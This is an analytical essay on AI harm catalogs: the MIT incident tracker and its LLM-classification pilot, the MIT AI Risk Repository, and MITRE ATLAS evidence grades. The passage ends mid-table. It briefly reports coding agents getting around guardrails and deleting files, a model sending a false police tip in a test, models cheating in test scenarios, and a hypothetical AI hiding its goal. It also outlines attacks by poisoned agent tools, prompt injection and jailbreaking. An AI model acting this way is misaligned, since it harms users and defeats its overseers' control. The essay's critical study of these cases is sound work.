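Annotation by hand is slow. Pittaras and McGregor's annotators needed 20 to 30 minutes per incident when they also had to create new labels, and 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels already existed. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a tool that gives the job to a large language model. It became the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

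In Mylius's original design, the tool calls a Claude model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model reads the raw reports, summarizes them, identifies the harms and assigns categories of risk and cause from the MIT AI Risk Repository. In the second, it scores the severity of each harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The ten types of harm are based on CSET's work. The tool also stores a short reason for every decision.

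The second call receives only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original articles had led to misclassifications. This should make the scores less sensitive to a journalist's choice of adjectives, but it could also remove the journalist's doubts about whether the harm happened. The score describes the harm as reported, so a catastrophe alleged in a single social media post could get the same 5 as one confirmed by a court.

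The AI Incident Database shows some of the tracker's labels on its own pages, under the heading "Machine-Classified". In its *Incident 283*, a small Texas newspaper posted parts of the Declaration of Independence, and Facebook's moderation software flagged them as hate speech. The machine labels list the AI as the main cause, the outcome as unintentional and the timing as post-deployment. Facebook acknowledged the mistake, so the case is well supported, but the labels would be the same if Facebook had denied it.

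The timing label is a poor guide to whether an incident happened in real use or in a test. On the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, 958 of 988 incidents are labeled post-deployment and only 22 pre-deployment. Even the boat race is labeled post-deployment. CSET's questions about tests make the distinction better, but far fewer incidents have answers to them.

### Ten incidents, two reviewers and eight models

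The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have used the tracker's output to describe trends, so it matters how well the model sorts the reports. In his first spot-checks, Mylius found that the model's severity score differed from a human's by 1 or 2 points for roughly 20% of incidents.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models' classifications of incidents with a consensus reached by human reviewers. The team chose 10 incidents, one from each of the seven risk domains in its classification and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the raw reports and classified each incident by severity of harm, cause, risk domain and subdomain, and level of risk under the European Union's AI Act. They then discussed their disagreements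 and agreed on a consensus answer. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

For severity, the team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic corrects for chance and treats large disagreements as much worse than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *E*ᵢⱼ), with *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of cases that the first rater scored *i* and the second scored *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater used each score. A disagreement between 2 and 3 has a weight of 1, and one between 1 and 4 has a weight of 9. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

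The two human reviewers reached a kappa of 0.31 on severity, which counts as "fair" on a standard scale. Their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. They may still have agreed on most scores. Each incident had ten severity scores, one for each type of harm, and many types probably didn't apply. When most scores are the same, a few large disagreements can lower kappa sharply. Still, a severity score from one expert is not a precise measurement.

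On the AI Act's risk levels, the humans did better, with a kappa of 0.56, and the models did worst. Four of the eight models had negative scores, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two humans on all five classifications. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer to repeated inputs 94% of the time on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69%.

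These results are encouraging but rest on very little data. For three of the five classifications, each of the 10 incidents had just one rating, so a single changed answer would move the rate of exact agreement by 10 percentage points. The 100 severity ratings come from the same 10 incidents, so they are not 100 independent tests. The team also improved the instructions using the same incidents it used for the final result, so some of the improvement may be specific to those cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges this problem and plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

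The comparison with humans also somewhat favors the models. The human figure compares the answers two reviewers gave before they talked, each with its own slips and quirks. The model's figure compares its answer with the one the reviewers agreed on afterwards, which should contain fewer slips. A model could therefore exceed the human figure without being better than either reviewer. A fairer test would compare both the model and a third reviewer with the same consensus.

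The pilot supports using Opus 4.6 to sort incidents roughly, but not treating small differences in the tracker's charts as real. The charts of AI Act risk levels need the most caution because the models had the most trouble with that kind of classification. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used it to estimate that 5% of reported incidents fall in the category the AI Act prohibits and 26% in the high-risk category.

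### Agreement does not make a report true

The reviewers were told to use only the evidence in the raw reports and to ignore anything else they knew about an incident. This was sensible, because the models had to work from the same reports. But it means the study could measure only how similarly people and models read a report, not whether the report was right.

Two reviewers given a confident retelling of the tank story, which is still Incident 29, could easily agree that an AI system failed unintentionally because it had learned the wrong feature. A language model could give the same answer as both of them, on every run. Kappa would be perfect, but there would still be no evidence that the Army ever built the classifier.

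The pilot measured the models' agreement with two readers, so its conclusion that they have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline" is easy to misunderstand. To test whether the models' classifications match what happened, the team would need incidents with an independent answer, such as a court finding or an official investigation, and would have to give the models only the earlier news stories. Even then, the test would cover only incidents that somebody had investigated.

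### What happened to the confidence rating?

The tracker once had a label that seems to rate the quality of the evidence. In Mylius's 2025 design, the tool assesses whether the reports on each incident contain enough information to classify it reliably, and gives the incident a "confidence" rating. An older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists this as "information quality/confidence in analysis".

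This rating is useful for finding thin reports, but it applies to the classification rather than the event. A detailed but false story could get a high rating because it contains answers to every question the model has to consider, while a short but true police notice could get a low one. The June 2026 pilot did not test the rating, so there is no published measure of how well it identifies even thin reports.

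It is also unclear whether readers can still see the confidence rating for each classification. In May 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative still listed "classification confidence" among the details shown for each incident. By June, its description listed the categories, the severity scores and possible causes identified by the model, but no longer mentioned confidence. The newer page includes a warning that the quality and detail of the reports vary, but this applies equally to all 1,600 incidents, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to trust.

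## The MIT AI Risk Repository: recording what documents say, not what has occurred

The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts alleged events into categories that Slattery and colleagues created for the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that other people have described in papers and reports. Each entry in the repository shows that somebody has written about a risk, whether or not the harm has ever happened.

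### From a framework to an entry

Slattery and colleagues first looked for documents that propose a general classification of risks from AI, which they call frameworks. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. Reference lists, later citations and experts' suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. They used software to put the most promising records first, screened the titles and abstracts of 7,945, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. In the journal version of their paper, published in March 2026, they report having since considered another 122 suggestions and accepted 31.

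The repository's inclusion rules exclude documents about a single kind of risk, industry or place. This is reasonable for a collection of broad classifications, but it would exclude even an excellent three-year study of wrongful arrests that followed from facial recognition errors in one city. A consultancy's report that names forty risks and gives no evidence for any of them could be included.

Once a document is included, a reviewer copies out each risk as the document presents it. A reviewer then codes the risk by cause, using three fields (entity, intent and timing), and by subject, using seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. Coders follow the source's wording and try not to guess at its intended meaning.

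Coding risks by the wording of the source has a drawback, which Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. Authors who blame developers for biased output may still write that "the model generates" it, and the coder then records AI as the cause. In the 2025 version of the preprint, 41% of risks are coded as caused by AI and 39% as caused by humans, but these figures depend partly on how the sources phrase their sentences.

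It is unclear how many people handle each entry. According to the preprint, one reviewer extracted all the risks and another coded them. But according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), a single author does both jobs from the second version onwards and takes unclear cases to the team. If that is right, one person extracted and coded roughly 950 of the 1,725 entries. The team was more careful about choosing documents, since two people screened the titles and abstracts from the original search. Nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would give the entries the same codes.

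### What the total counts

The repository has grown quickly:

| Version | Date | Documents | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | Over 1,000 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 |

In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's live repository page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gave a total of over 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. The Initiative's *About Us* page still gave the version 3 figures in November 2026, so it helps to cite the version along with any count.

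The growth is a poor measure of how many new dangers people have discovered, because some authors divide the subject more finely than others. The first 43 documents supplied about 18 risks each on average. The nine documents added in April 2025 supplied about 600, or 67 each, according to the version history in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The same update announced about 200 new categories in version 4, although the published totals rose by only 113.

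An entry can be a category or a subcategory, so a framework with one heading for privacy and three kinds of privacy risk under it could add four entries. The collection also includes documents that overlap, such as three successive classifications by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, and both the interim and the full version of an international report on AI safety. A risk that appears in several of these documents can be counted several times, although Slattery and colleagues write in one passage of "1,725 distinct risks".

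The total also includes 87 entries that the team set aside when coding the collection by cause, because they did not fit its definition of a risk. One source, for example, had listed "governance - regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk. Without these entries, the total would be 1,638.

None of this makes the database worse as an index, since an index should list a topic under every document that discusses it. But "researchers have identified more than 1,700 risks from AI" sounds like a count of separate things that could go wrong, and nobody has made that count.

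### Evidence that a document names a risk

The live page promises that the database links each risk to "supporting evidence (quotes, page numbers)". A reader coming from the AI Incident Database might expect supporting evidence to be a news report or a court filing. Here it is the passage in which the authors name the risk. The columns that Slattery and colleagues describe make this clear:

| Columns | What a reader learns |
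|---|---|
| Title, abstract, author, year and outlet | Which document the risk comes from |
| Name and description of the category and subcategory | How its authors describe the risk |
| Page number | Where to find the passage |
| Entity, intent and timing | What would cause the harm, whether on purpose, and at what stage |
| Domain and subdomain | What the risk is about |

These columns record only who says that the risk exists, which is one of the five questions about the invented airline entry. Readers have to look in the source document to find out whether the harm has happened, in what setting, whether anyone can repeat it and how often it occurs, and the document may not include this information.

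A quotation with a page number still lets a reader check in a minute that the compilers haven't invented or distorted a risk, which was harder to do for the mushroom entry on the specification gaming list. The quotation is evidence of what somebody wrote, but not of whether the writer was right.

The preprint also mentions "additional evidence where relevant" among the details attached to entries but doesn't define it. This is probably more text from the same document, since the live page describes evidence as quotes and page numbers. Some of that text may well describe real events, because many frameworks illustrate their risks with examples. But no column marks whether a quotation is about something that has happened, so a reader would have to open the entry and read it to find out.

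An example from the preprint's own descriptions of the subdomains shows why it would be risky to treat such passages as proof. On privacy, Slattery and colleagues mention Samsung employees who leaked confidential material by using ChatGPT for coding tasks. They cite two of their source documents for this, but one is from 2021 and can't contain the story, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

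The paper's part on weapons states that a small pharmaceutical company used generative AI in 2022 to "develop 40,000 chemical nerve agents in less than six hours". The company's program produced designs for molecules that it predicted would be toxic, but nobody manufactured 40,000 chemicals. The exercise was alarming, but it was a computer experiment, and "develop" makes it sound like a real-world event. These are small slips in a long paper, but an evidential label would help to catch them, because someone would have to decide which kind of case each one was.

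### "Post-deployment" is a stage, not a date

The timing field looks like the closest thing the repository has to such a label. Coders put 13% of risks under "pre-deployment", 62% under "post-deployment" and 25% under "other". The 62% could easily be mistaken for risks that have shown up in real use.

The repository's timing field records a stage in the life of an AI system, not whether a harm has occurred. A post-deployment risk is one that its source document presents as arising after a model has been trained and put into use. Slattery and colleagues interpret deployment as the point when end users, rather than just developers, are using a product. A harm that nobody has ever seen can therefore be classed as post-deployment, as can one that happens every day. A pre-deployment risk need not have been observed in a laboratory either. One of the team's examples is that bad code may create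 vulnerabilities in a model. "Other" covers risks that span both stages and risks whose source gives no clear time.

The figures for individual subdomains also show that "post-deployment" does not mean "observed". The label applies to 85% of risks of false or misleading information and 88% of risks of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, although AI-assisted mass harm is not better documented than chatbot errors. Chatbots have been giving users made-up information for years, and at least one leading law firm has had to apologize to a judge for such errors.

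People close to the project have described the field in ways that can be mistaken for a record of events. In the interview *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024), published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Slattery said that most of the risks "were caused by AI systems" and "were found after the AI model was trained and deployed". He was reporting the shares of risks coded that way in the repository's first version, 51% and 65% respectively. But "were caused" and "were found" suggest that the risks had already occurred. "Authors describe most of the risks as arising after deployment" would have been safer.

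Another reason the codes can't separate observed harms from expected ones is that the AI Incident Database shows the same codes on its records of alleged events, where a language model assigns them. An alleged event and a forecast can therefore both be coded "post-deployment", and readers can distinguish them only by which catalog they come from.

The history of the two sets of codes helps explain the gap. Slattery and colleagues adapted the codes for cause from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of ways an AI system might become dangerous, including by repeatedly improving itself. There is little need to mark which pathways have occurred in a classification of hypothetical ones.

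The codes for subject come instead from a 2022 classification by Weidinger and colleagues. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, their 2021 paper, marks risks as "observed" or "anticipated", and in March 2025 it was the most cited document in the repository. The database has no column for this mark, so it appears only where an extractor happened to quote it. The mark would have been among the easiest of the missing details to keep, at least for the documents that supply it.

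### Fake news and bioweapons

Slattery and colleagues use two example risks to explain their coding. In the first, a person uses a language model to generate fake news for political gain. The second is "AI may be used to create bioweapons".

People have already done the first. There is no publicly known case of the second, although many researchers take the possibility very seriously. The preprint gives the timing for both examples, and for fake news it also gives the cause as external and on purpose. The table fills in the rest from the repository's final definitions:

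| | Fake news for political gain | AI-assisted bioweapons |
|---|---|---|
| Has it happened? | Yes | No publicly known case |
| Entity | Human | Human |
| Intent | Intentional | Intentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment |
| Domain | Malicious actors and misuse | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Subdomain | Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |

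Readers need the first row most, but it is the only row without a column in the database. The codes for the two risks match until the last row, where they differ because the risks are about different things.

The subdomain is not even a rough guide to whether a risk has already occurred or is only expected. The weapons subdomain, for example, also covers cheaper and more effective malware, so criminals writing malicious code with a chatbot's help would have the same codes in every field as terrorists designing a pathogen.

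The source column is a slightly better substitute, if the reader knows the sources. Two of the nine frameworks added in December 2025 came from studies of real cases: a classification of generative AI failures based on 499 publicly reported incidents, and a MITRE report on chatbots that drew on 135. A risk category from either document probably has at least one alleged event behind it. The same update added a paper that models possible pathways to six catastrophic risks, including sudden loss of control. The repository records risks from all three documents in the same columns. A user could filter by document to partly separate risks with reported cases from those that are only expected, but only after reading 74 documents, or at least their methods sections.

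In a testimonial on the *About Us* page, Madhu Srikumar of the nonprofit Partnership on AI praises the repository as a taxonomy of "observed and anticipated" risks. The repository does contain many of both, but it doesn't show which are which.

### What the compilers claim for it

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They state that the database does not convey the impact or likelihood of risks, or how one risk affects another. They also warn that including a risk does not mean they endorse its importance or its framing in the source document. They want to show what the literature contains, so leaving out a risk they found unconvincing would defeat the purpose.

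The repository also acknowledges weaknesses in the literature. Of the 65 documents in version 3, seven were systematic reviews, 20 were narrative reviews, in which authors choose what to discuss without a fixed search procedure, and seven relied on consulting experts. Another 25 did not describe their method in any detail. Only eight documents explicitly defined "risk", and six of those definitions include probability or likelihood, which the repository leaves out.

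Appearing in many documents does not confirm a risk, just as appearing in many publications did not confirm the tank story. In version 3, 57% of documents discuss cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and 21% discuss competitive dynamics, or races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems. The first figure could be higher because the danger is better established, or because authors who review earlier lists tend to copy their headings. Thirty-seven documents that name a risk are independent evidence of it only if their authors studied it separately, and most of these authors appear to have drawn at least partly on each other's papers.

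The repository's best defense is that it was never meant to settle such questions. Slattery and colleagues describe it as a common foundation for debate, not "a definitive source of truth". It serves that purpose well. Before it existed, one author could use "privacy" when discussing a model that leaks its training data and another when discussing freedom from government surveillance, and a reader might not notice the difference. The repository puts the two descriptions side by side with their sources.

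It also shows which risks people have neglected. On average, a framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Only 7% of documents discuss risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% discuss the welfare of AI systems. A company that bases its risk assessment on a single framework will probably miss something, and can use the repository to find out what. People can use the repository in all these ways without knowing whether a harm has occurred.

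The defense is less convincing for one claim in the journal version. Slattery and colleagues suggest there that their mapping reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, or "areas where risks are well understood and manageable". The database doesn't record likelihood or severity, so it can't identify such areas. It can show that authors discuss a subject often, but they may do so because nobody knows how to manage it.

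They also suggest that regulators could use technical standards to address the 42% of risks attributed to AI systems. That figure is a share of the entries, and the share of the danger may be very different. They are more careful elsewhere in the same article, where they discuss why more risks fall after deployment than before it and note that the right balance would depend on evidence about frequency and severity that is "beyond the scope of this review".

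The MIT AI Risk Initiative directs people who want to know what has happened to its incident tracker. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, the research group where the initiative is based, makes the same division in a set of slides. He uses the repository to answer "What are the risks?" and incident tracking to cover harms "already occurring". The initiative gives its most explicit advice in a guidance file, which says to use the tracker for observed harms and to "distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks".

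That is good advice, but few human readers will open a file written to help AI assistants answer questions about the project. A similar sentence at the top of the database would do more good.

This advice is slightly oversimplified. Many of the repository's entries describe things that have already happened, such as toxic output from early chatbots, so "predicted" is the wrong word for them. The *About Us* page describes the tracker as a catalog of incidents in which AI "has already caused harm", but the tracker's records come from the AI Incident Database, which also includes allegations and near harms. Following the advice still helps, because it takes a reader from descriptions of risks to reports of events, but those reports are not all established facts.

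### Three thousand reports

The preprint's summary and introduction both wrongly state as fact that AI systems caused harm, or nearly did, in more than 3,000 "real-world instances" recorded in that other database.

The preprint's figure matches the number of reports that the database's editors counted in 2024. The database had just over 750 incidents then, with about four reports for each, so the preprint overstates the number of incidents by a factor of about four. The figure was still wrong when the team revised the preprint in 2025, and would be wrong even today, when the database has about 1,700 incidents.

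The mistake is easy to make because the AI Incident Database itself has used the phrase "2,000+ incident reports", which a hurried reader could take to mean 2,000 incidents. The sentence also presents allegations as facts. An accurate version would be "more than 750 alleged incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm".

The sentence opens a paper that presents 1,612 risks. Nobody had matched the incidents to individual entries in the repository, and many entries may have no recorded cases while a few have hundreds. A reader who compares the two numbers could easily conclude, wrongly, that there are about two recorded cases for every risk. The introduction to the journal version no longer contains the sentence, but the preprint is still online, and people who copied the figure from it are unlikely to go back and check.

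### What 272 experts expect

The repository's biggest gap is that it doesn't indicate which risks matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) begins to fill that gap with a survey of 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and AI safety institutes about the repository's 24 subdomains.

They used the Delphi method, which MIT Sloan describes as a structured process that gathers expert judgments over several rounds to clarify where experts agree and disagree. For each risk and each of ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They considered 2025 to 2030 under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks.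 In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

The main results are in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%:

- AI systems with dangerous capabilities
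- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- the concentration of power.

All 24 stayed above 5%.

The survey shows that the repository's counts are a poor guide to a risk's importance. The experts named competitive dynamics among the five risks with the most severe expected harms, but only 1% of entries in version 3 of the repository are about it. Toxic content accounts for 8% of entries and was not among the five.

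The survey's results are expert judgments about catastrophes that nobody has observed. The survey page quotes the experts' reasons, and some refer to current conditions, such as the energy use of data centers, but each expert relied on their own judgment to get from those conditions to a probability of catastrophe by 2030. Repeated rounds can expose careless answers and unstated assumptions, but they can't supply data that don't exist, and agreement at the end may partly reflect experts moving toward one another's answers. In the terms used for the other catalogs, the results are speculation, though unusually disciplined, with numbers, a deadline and a definition of what would count as a catastrophe.

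That definition is broader than the word "catastrophic" suggests. An outcome could qualify by causing more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilization-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count, but most readers of the headline "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" will think of the deaths.

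Nor can anyone combine the 18 estimates into one. Suppose that each risk had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe and that the 18 were independent of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would then be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or about 85%. If instead all 18 would happen together or not at all, the chance would be 10%. The truth presumably lies somewhere between, because the risks overlap. A single devastating cyberattack could count under weapons and cyberattacks, under dangerous capabilities, and perhaps under competitive dynamics too if a company had rushed out the model that made it possible. The published figures for separate risks don't show how much overlap the experts had in mind.

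Unlike most entries in the repository, these forecasts can eventually be checked, at least partly. If several of the 18 catastrophes have happened by the end of 2030, the experts will seem to have foreseen them. But they won't be proven wrong if none has happened. If the risks were independent and every estimate of 10% were exactly right, there would still be a 15% chance that none of the catastrophes happened in the five years.

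## MITRE ATLAS: a grade of evidence on every technique

The MIT AI Risk Repository has no column for whether a harm has already occurred, but MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of ways to attack AI systems, has a field for much the same purpose. Since September 2025, each ATLAS entry has had a grade for the evidence behind it.

According to MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATT&CK also tracks attackers, and its October 2026 release covers 182 groups and 61 campaigns. Both catalogs group techniques by tactic. A tactic is an attacker's aim, such as stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques.

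### Three grades, and one example of each

The field is called "technique maturity", and MITRE ATLAS defines it as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. It has three values:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked on a realistic AI system, either in a demonstration or in a red team exercise, where friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.
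- Realized: a threat actor, meaning a person or group with hostile aims, has used it in a real incident against a system that uses AI.

All three grades appear within one family of techniques in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). AI agents often rely on tools, add-on programs that let them do things like send email or search files. A poisoned tool seems to work normally while secretly serving an attacker. Hidden harmful code in the tool is graded Realized, and the entry cites a report by the security company Koi about an email tool that stole users' messages. Misleading instructions in the tool's description are graded Demonstrated, and misleading replies that the tool sends back while the agent is working are graded Feasible.

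A company that uses agents can learn from these grades that hidden code has already harmed someone, while ATLAS lists the other two methods as having worked only in tests. It could not learn this from the titles and descriptions. Descriptions at every grade tend to begin "Adversaries may", whether or not any adversary has used the technique.

In 2026 the ATLAS website also gained a filter for the grade. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, write that it helps users "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats". For instance, a bank with a small security team could use it to look at the Realized techniques first.

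"Emerging" is slightly misleading for the lower grades because it suggests that these techniques are new and moving up the grades. One sub-technique, working out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model, has been in the catalog since May 2021 and is still only Feasible. Criminals may never use it, perhaps because there is little money in it.

### How many techniques hold each grade

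The July 2026 release has 178 entries:

| Grade | Techniques | Sub-techniques | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 5 | 13 | 18 (10%) |
| Demonstrated | 51 | 41 | 92 (52%) |
| Realized | 45 | 23 | 68 (38%) |
| Total | 101 | 77 | 178 |

These figures will date quickly. ATLAS had only 112 entries in September 2025, and it now has a new release every month.

The 38% figure is not the share of known attacks on AI that attackers have used. Many Realized entries are ordinary steps that an attacker might take against any target, such as logging in with a stolen password or acquiring consumer hardware. For 22 of the 68 Realized entries, the only platform listed is "Enterprise", with no type of AI system. These steps belong in a catalog of how attacks unfold, but readers learn little from them about the weaknesses of AI. The entries also overlap, so a single incident with a poisoned email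 tool is enough to make both the broad technique and one of its sub-techniques Realized.

Broad entries also get higher grades. About 45% of techniques are Realized, compared with 30% of sub-techniques, as one would expect if a broad entry needs only one real incident of any kind. The totals therefore depend on how finely MITRE divides the subject, and they can change even if attackers do nothing new. For example, when MITRE added three sub-techniques for poisoned tools in July 2026, each grade gained one entry.

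### Who assigns a grade, and from what source?

Each entry has a single grade, with no field for who assigned it, when, or on what evidence. Cunningham and Dotter say that outsiders can propose techniques and case studies, but it is unclear who decides the grade.

The list of references is empty for 57 of the 68 Realized entries, although a few of these have a link in their text. To find the incident behind a grade, a reader will usually have to search the case studies, which are in a separate part of the data. By contrast, every entry in the specification gaming list links to a source, but none has a grade.

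The entry on phishing with deepfakes shows why the missing source matters. In this kind of fraud, a criminal imitates someone's voice or face to get money or passwords. The description cites an FBI warning about callers posing as senior officials and ten records from the AI Incident Database, including one in which the engineering firm Arup reportedly lost $25 million. Yet the technique's grade is Feasible, the lowest of the three.

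The deepfake entry does not explain its grade. The reason may be that "Realized" requires an incident that targets a system using AI, and these criminals were targeting people. But MITRE does not seem to apply that requirement consistently. It grades using a language model to generate malicious commands as Realized, and its example is a campaign by the hacking group APT28, in which AI was the attacker's tool. Alternatively, the deepfake grade may be out of date or a mistake, since the entry was only about three months old in July.

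### Only the highest grade

Each entry has only one grade, even if the technique has worked in a laboratory, in a red team exercise and in a real attack. That grade appears to be the highest that applies. MITRE has divided 25 techniques into sub-techniques, and no sub-technique has a higher grade than its parent technique.

A technique's grade can mislead readers who don't check its sub-techniques. Of the 51 sub-techniques under Realized techniques, 28 have a lower grade. Prompt injection, which means getting a language model to follow an attacker's instructions, is Realized, and so is its direct form, in which the attacker types to the model. The indirect form, in which the model picks up the instructions from a document or website, is only Demonstrated.

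The highest grade, "Realized", also doesn't show what evidence exists at the lower grades. Researchers may have published code that lets anyone repeat the attack, or the only evidence may be one company's account of a break-in. Someone who needs repeatable results, for example to test a defense, can't pick them out by filtering for "Realized".

### What a grade does not cover

The scale has no grade for a technique that nobody has shown to work. It needs no fourth grade if MITRE admits only techniques that have worked somewhere, which would be a sensible rule. But it is hard to check that every entry meets that rule. For example, tampering with the supply of AI hardware is graded Feasible, and its entry consists of two general sentences with no references. Researchers may have shown that this works against AI systems in particular, or MITRE may have graded it Feasible only because the scale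 has no lower grade.

An easy attack can also have a low grade. ATLAS grades reading a company's research in academic journals as Feasible, but reading it in preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, as Demonstrated. Attackers can read both, so the difference presumably reflects which cases are on record.

A single grade can also cover very different systems. Jailbreaking, or getting a model to produce what its developer has told it to withhold, is graded Realized for both generative AI and agents. MITRE notes that developers keep updating their models to resist jailbreaks. A real attack on one chatbot in 2023 would justify the grade, but it would be weak evidence about a different company's model released last month. The grade doesn't give a date or product, so a reader can't tell which models it applies to.

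A technique needs only one incident to be graded "Realized", so the grade does not show how frequent the attacks are. The entries don't record the number of attacks or the number of systems exposed to them. A filter set to "Realized" would show the poisoned email tool and hide phishing with deepfakes, for which the catalog cites ten incident records. Anyone who used the filter to decide which staff training to pay for could easily get the priorities backwards.

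### Would the scale suit failures without an attacker?

Despite these problems, ATLAS readers can find the grade of evidence for a technique in its entry, which readers of the two research lists cannot do. The same three grades might also suit those lists, and good cases to test them on are the boat that circled the same targets in CoastRunners and the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin.

ATLAS grades techniques, but neither agent used one against anybody. If we read "technique" as "failure", both cases are Feasible because both happened in research, and so far that grade seems right.

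ATLAS reserves its highest grade, "Realized", for techniques used by a threat actor. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected real cases in which coding agents got around guardrails and deleted important files. Nobody was attacking in these cases, so no number of them would qualify as Realized. ATLAS already has a Realized technique in which an attacker makes an agent destroy data. If two companies lost the same files to the same agent, the loss would therefore count as Realized only at the company that was attacked.

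This part is easy to repair by rewording the grades and adding one below Feasible:

| Grade | In ATLAS | For failures without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Not shown | No such grade | Nobody reports having seen it |
| Feasible | Worked in research | Happened in research |
| Demonstrated | Worked on a realistic system in a test | Happened in a test of a realistic system |
| Realized | Used by a threat actor in a real incident | Happened in ordinary use |

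Under the new wording, the boat race and CoinRun stay at Feasible, but the Roomba that reportedly learned to drive backwards becomes Realized because it was cleaning somebody's home. It would outrank CoinRun despite much weaker evidence. The field is supposed to record the level of evidence, but its values mostly describe the setting. ATLAS has this weakness too, since a poorly documented attack can outrank a laboratory result that many teams have repeated. Failures without an attacker need separate fields for the setting and the quality of the account.

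When a failure involves no attacker, "demonstrated" is also much weaker evidence that it will happen in ordinary use. If a red team breaks into a realistic system, a criminal who learns the method can use it on purpose, so the exercise is a good reason to expect real attacks. The CoinRun agent failed because researchers moved the coin, and nobody else has a motive to do that. Even if an agent failed the same way in a realistic test, the frequency of the failure in ordinary use would depend on how often circumstances happened to change in the relevant way, which the test could not measure.

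Sometimes a person would have a motive to exploit an AI system's failure. Suppose a warehouse's patrol robot was supposed to learn to follow the guards but learned to follow anyone in a uniform. A thief who put on a uniform to lead it away would be a threat actor, and this would count as an attack on an AI system. It would not be an attack if the robot wandered off after a mail carrier, though the robot would have learned the same wrong goal. We therefore can't judge how well established the failure is by whether a thief is involved.

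A single grade of evidence is also harder to apply to goal misgeneralization than to attacks. An attack has worked if the attacker got what they were after, and others can often check that. But an entry titled "Agent learns to go right instead of getting the coin" combines an observed behavior with an inferred goal, and a single grade would seem to apply equally to both.

The added grade, "Not shown", would matter most for A2, the imagined system that hides its real goal from its designers. Under the current ATLAS scale, an editor would have to leave A2 out or grade it "Feasible", the same grade as CoinRun, even though A2 is only a thought experiment.

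## The same five claims placed in each catalog

The current ATLAS scale has no grade that would separate A2, a thought experiment, from the CoinRun experiment. Other catalogs would separate them easily but miss different distinctions. Running the same five claims through every collection's rules makes these differences easier to see:

- A post on Twitter reports that a Roomba learned to drive backwards.
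- In the CoinRun experiment, an agent ran past the coin it was meant to collect.
- A2, an imagined AI system, hides its real goal from its designers.
- In July 2026, during a test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website.
- In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published the rates at which AI models cheated across 25 test scenarios.

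In the table, "rule" means that a catalog's published definition or admission rule determines the placement. "Judgment" means that an editor would still have to decide, and the placement shown is only the most likely one.

| Claim | Specification gaming list | Goal misgeneralization examples | AI Incident Database | MIT AI Risk Repository | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba | Yes, already listed | No (rule) | No (judgment) | No (rule) | No (rule) |
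| CoinRun | No (rule) | Yes (rule) | Not an incident (rule) | No (rule) | No (rule) |
| A2 | No (rule) | No (rule) | Not an incident (rule) | Only through a broader document (judgment) | No (rule) |
| False tip | Probably not (judgment) | Not enough information (judgment) | Incident (judgment) | No (rule) | No (rule) |
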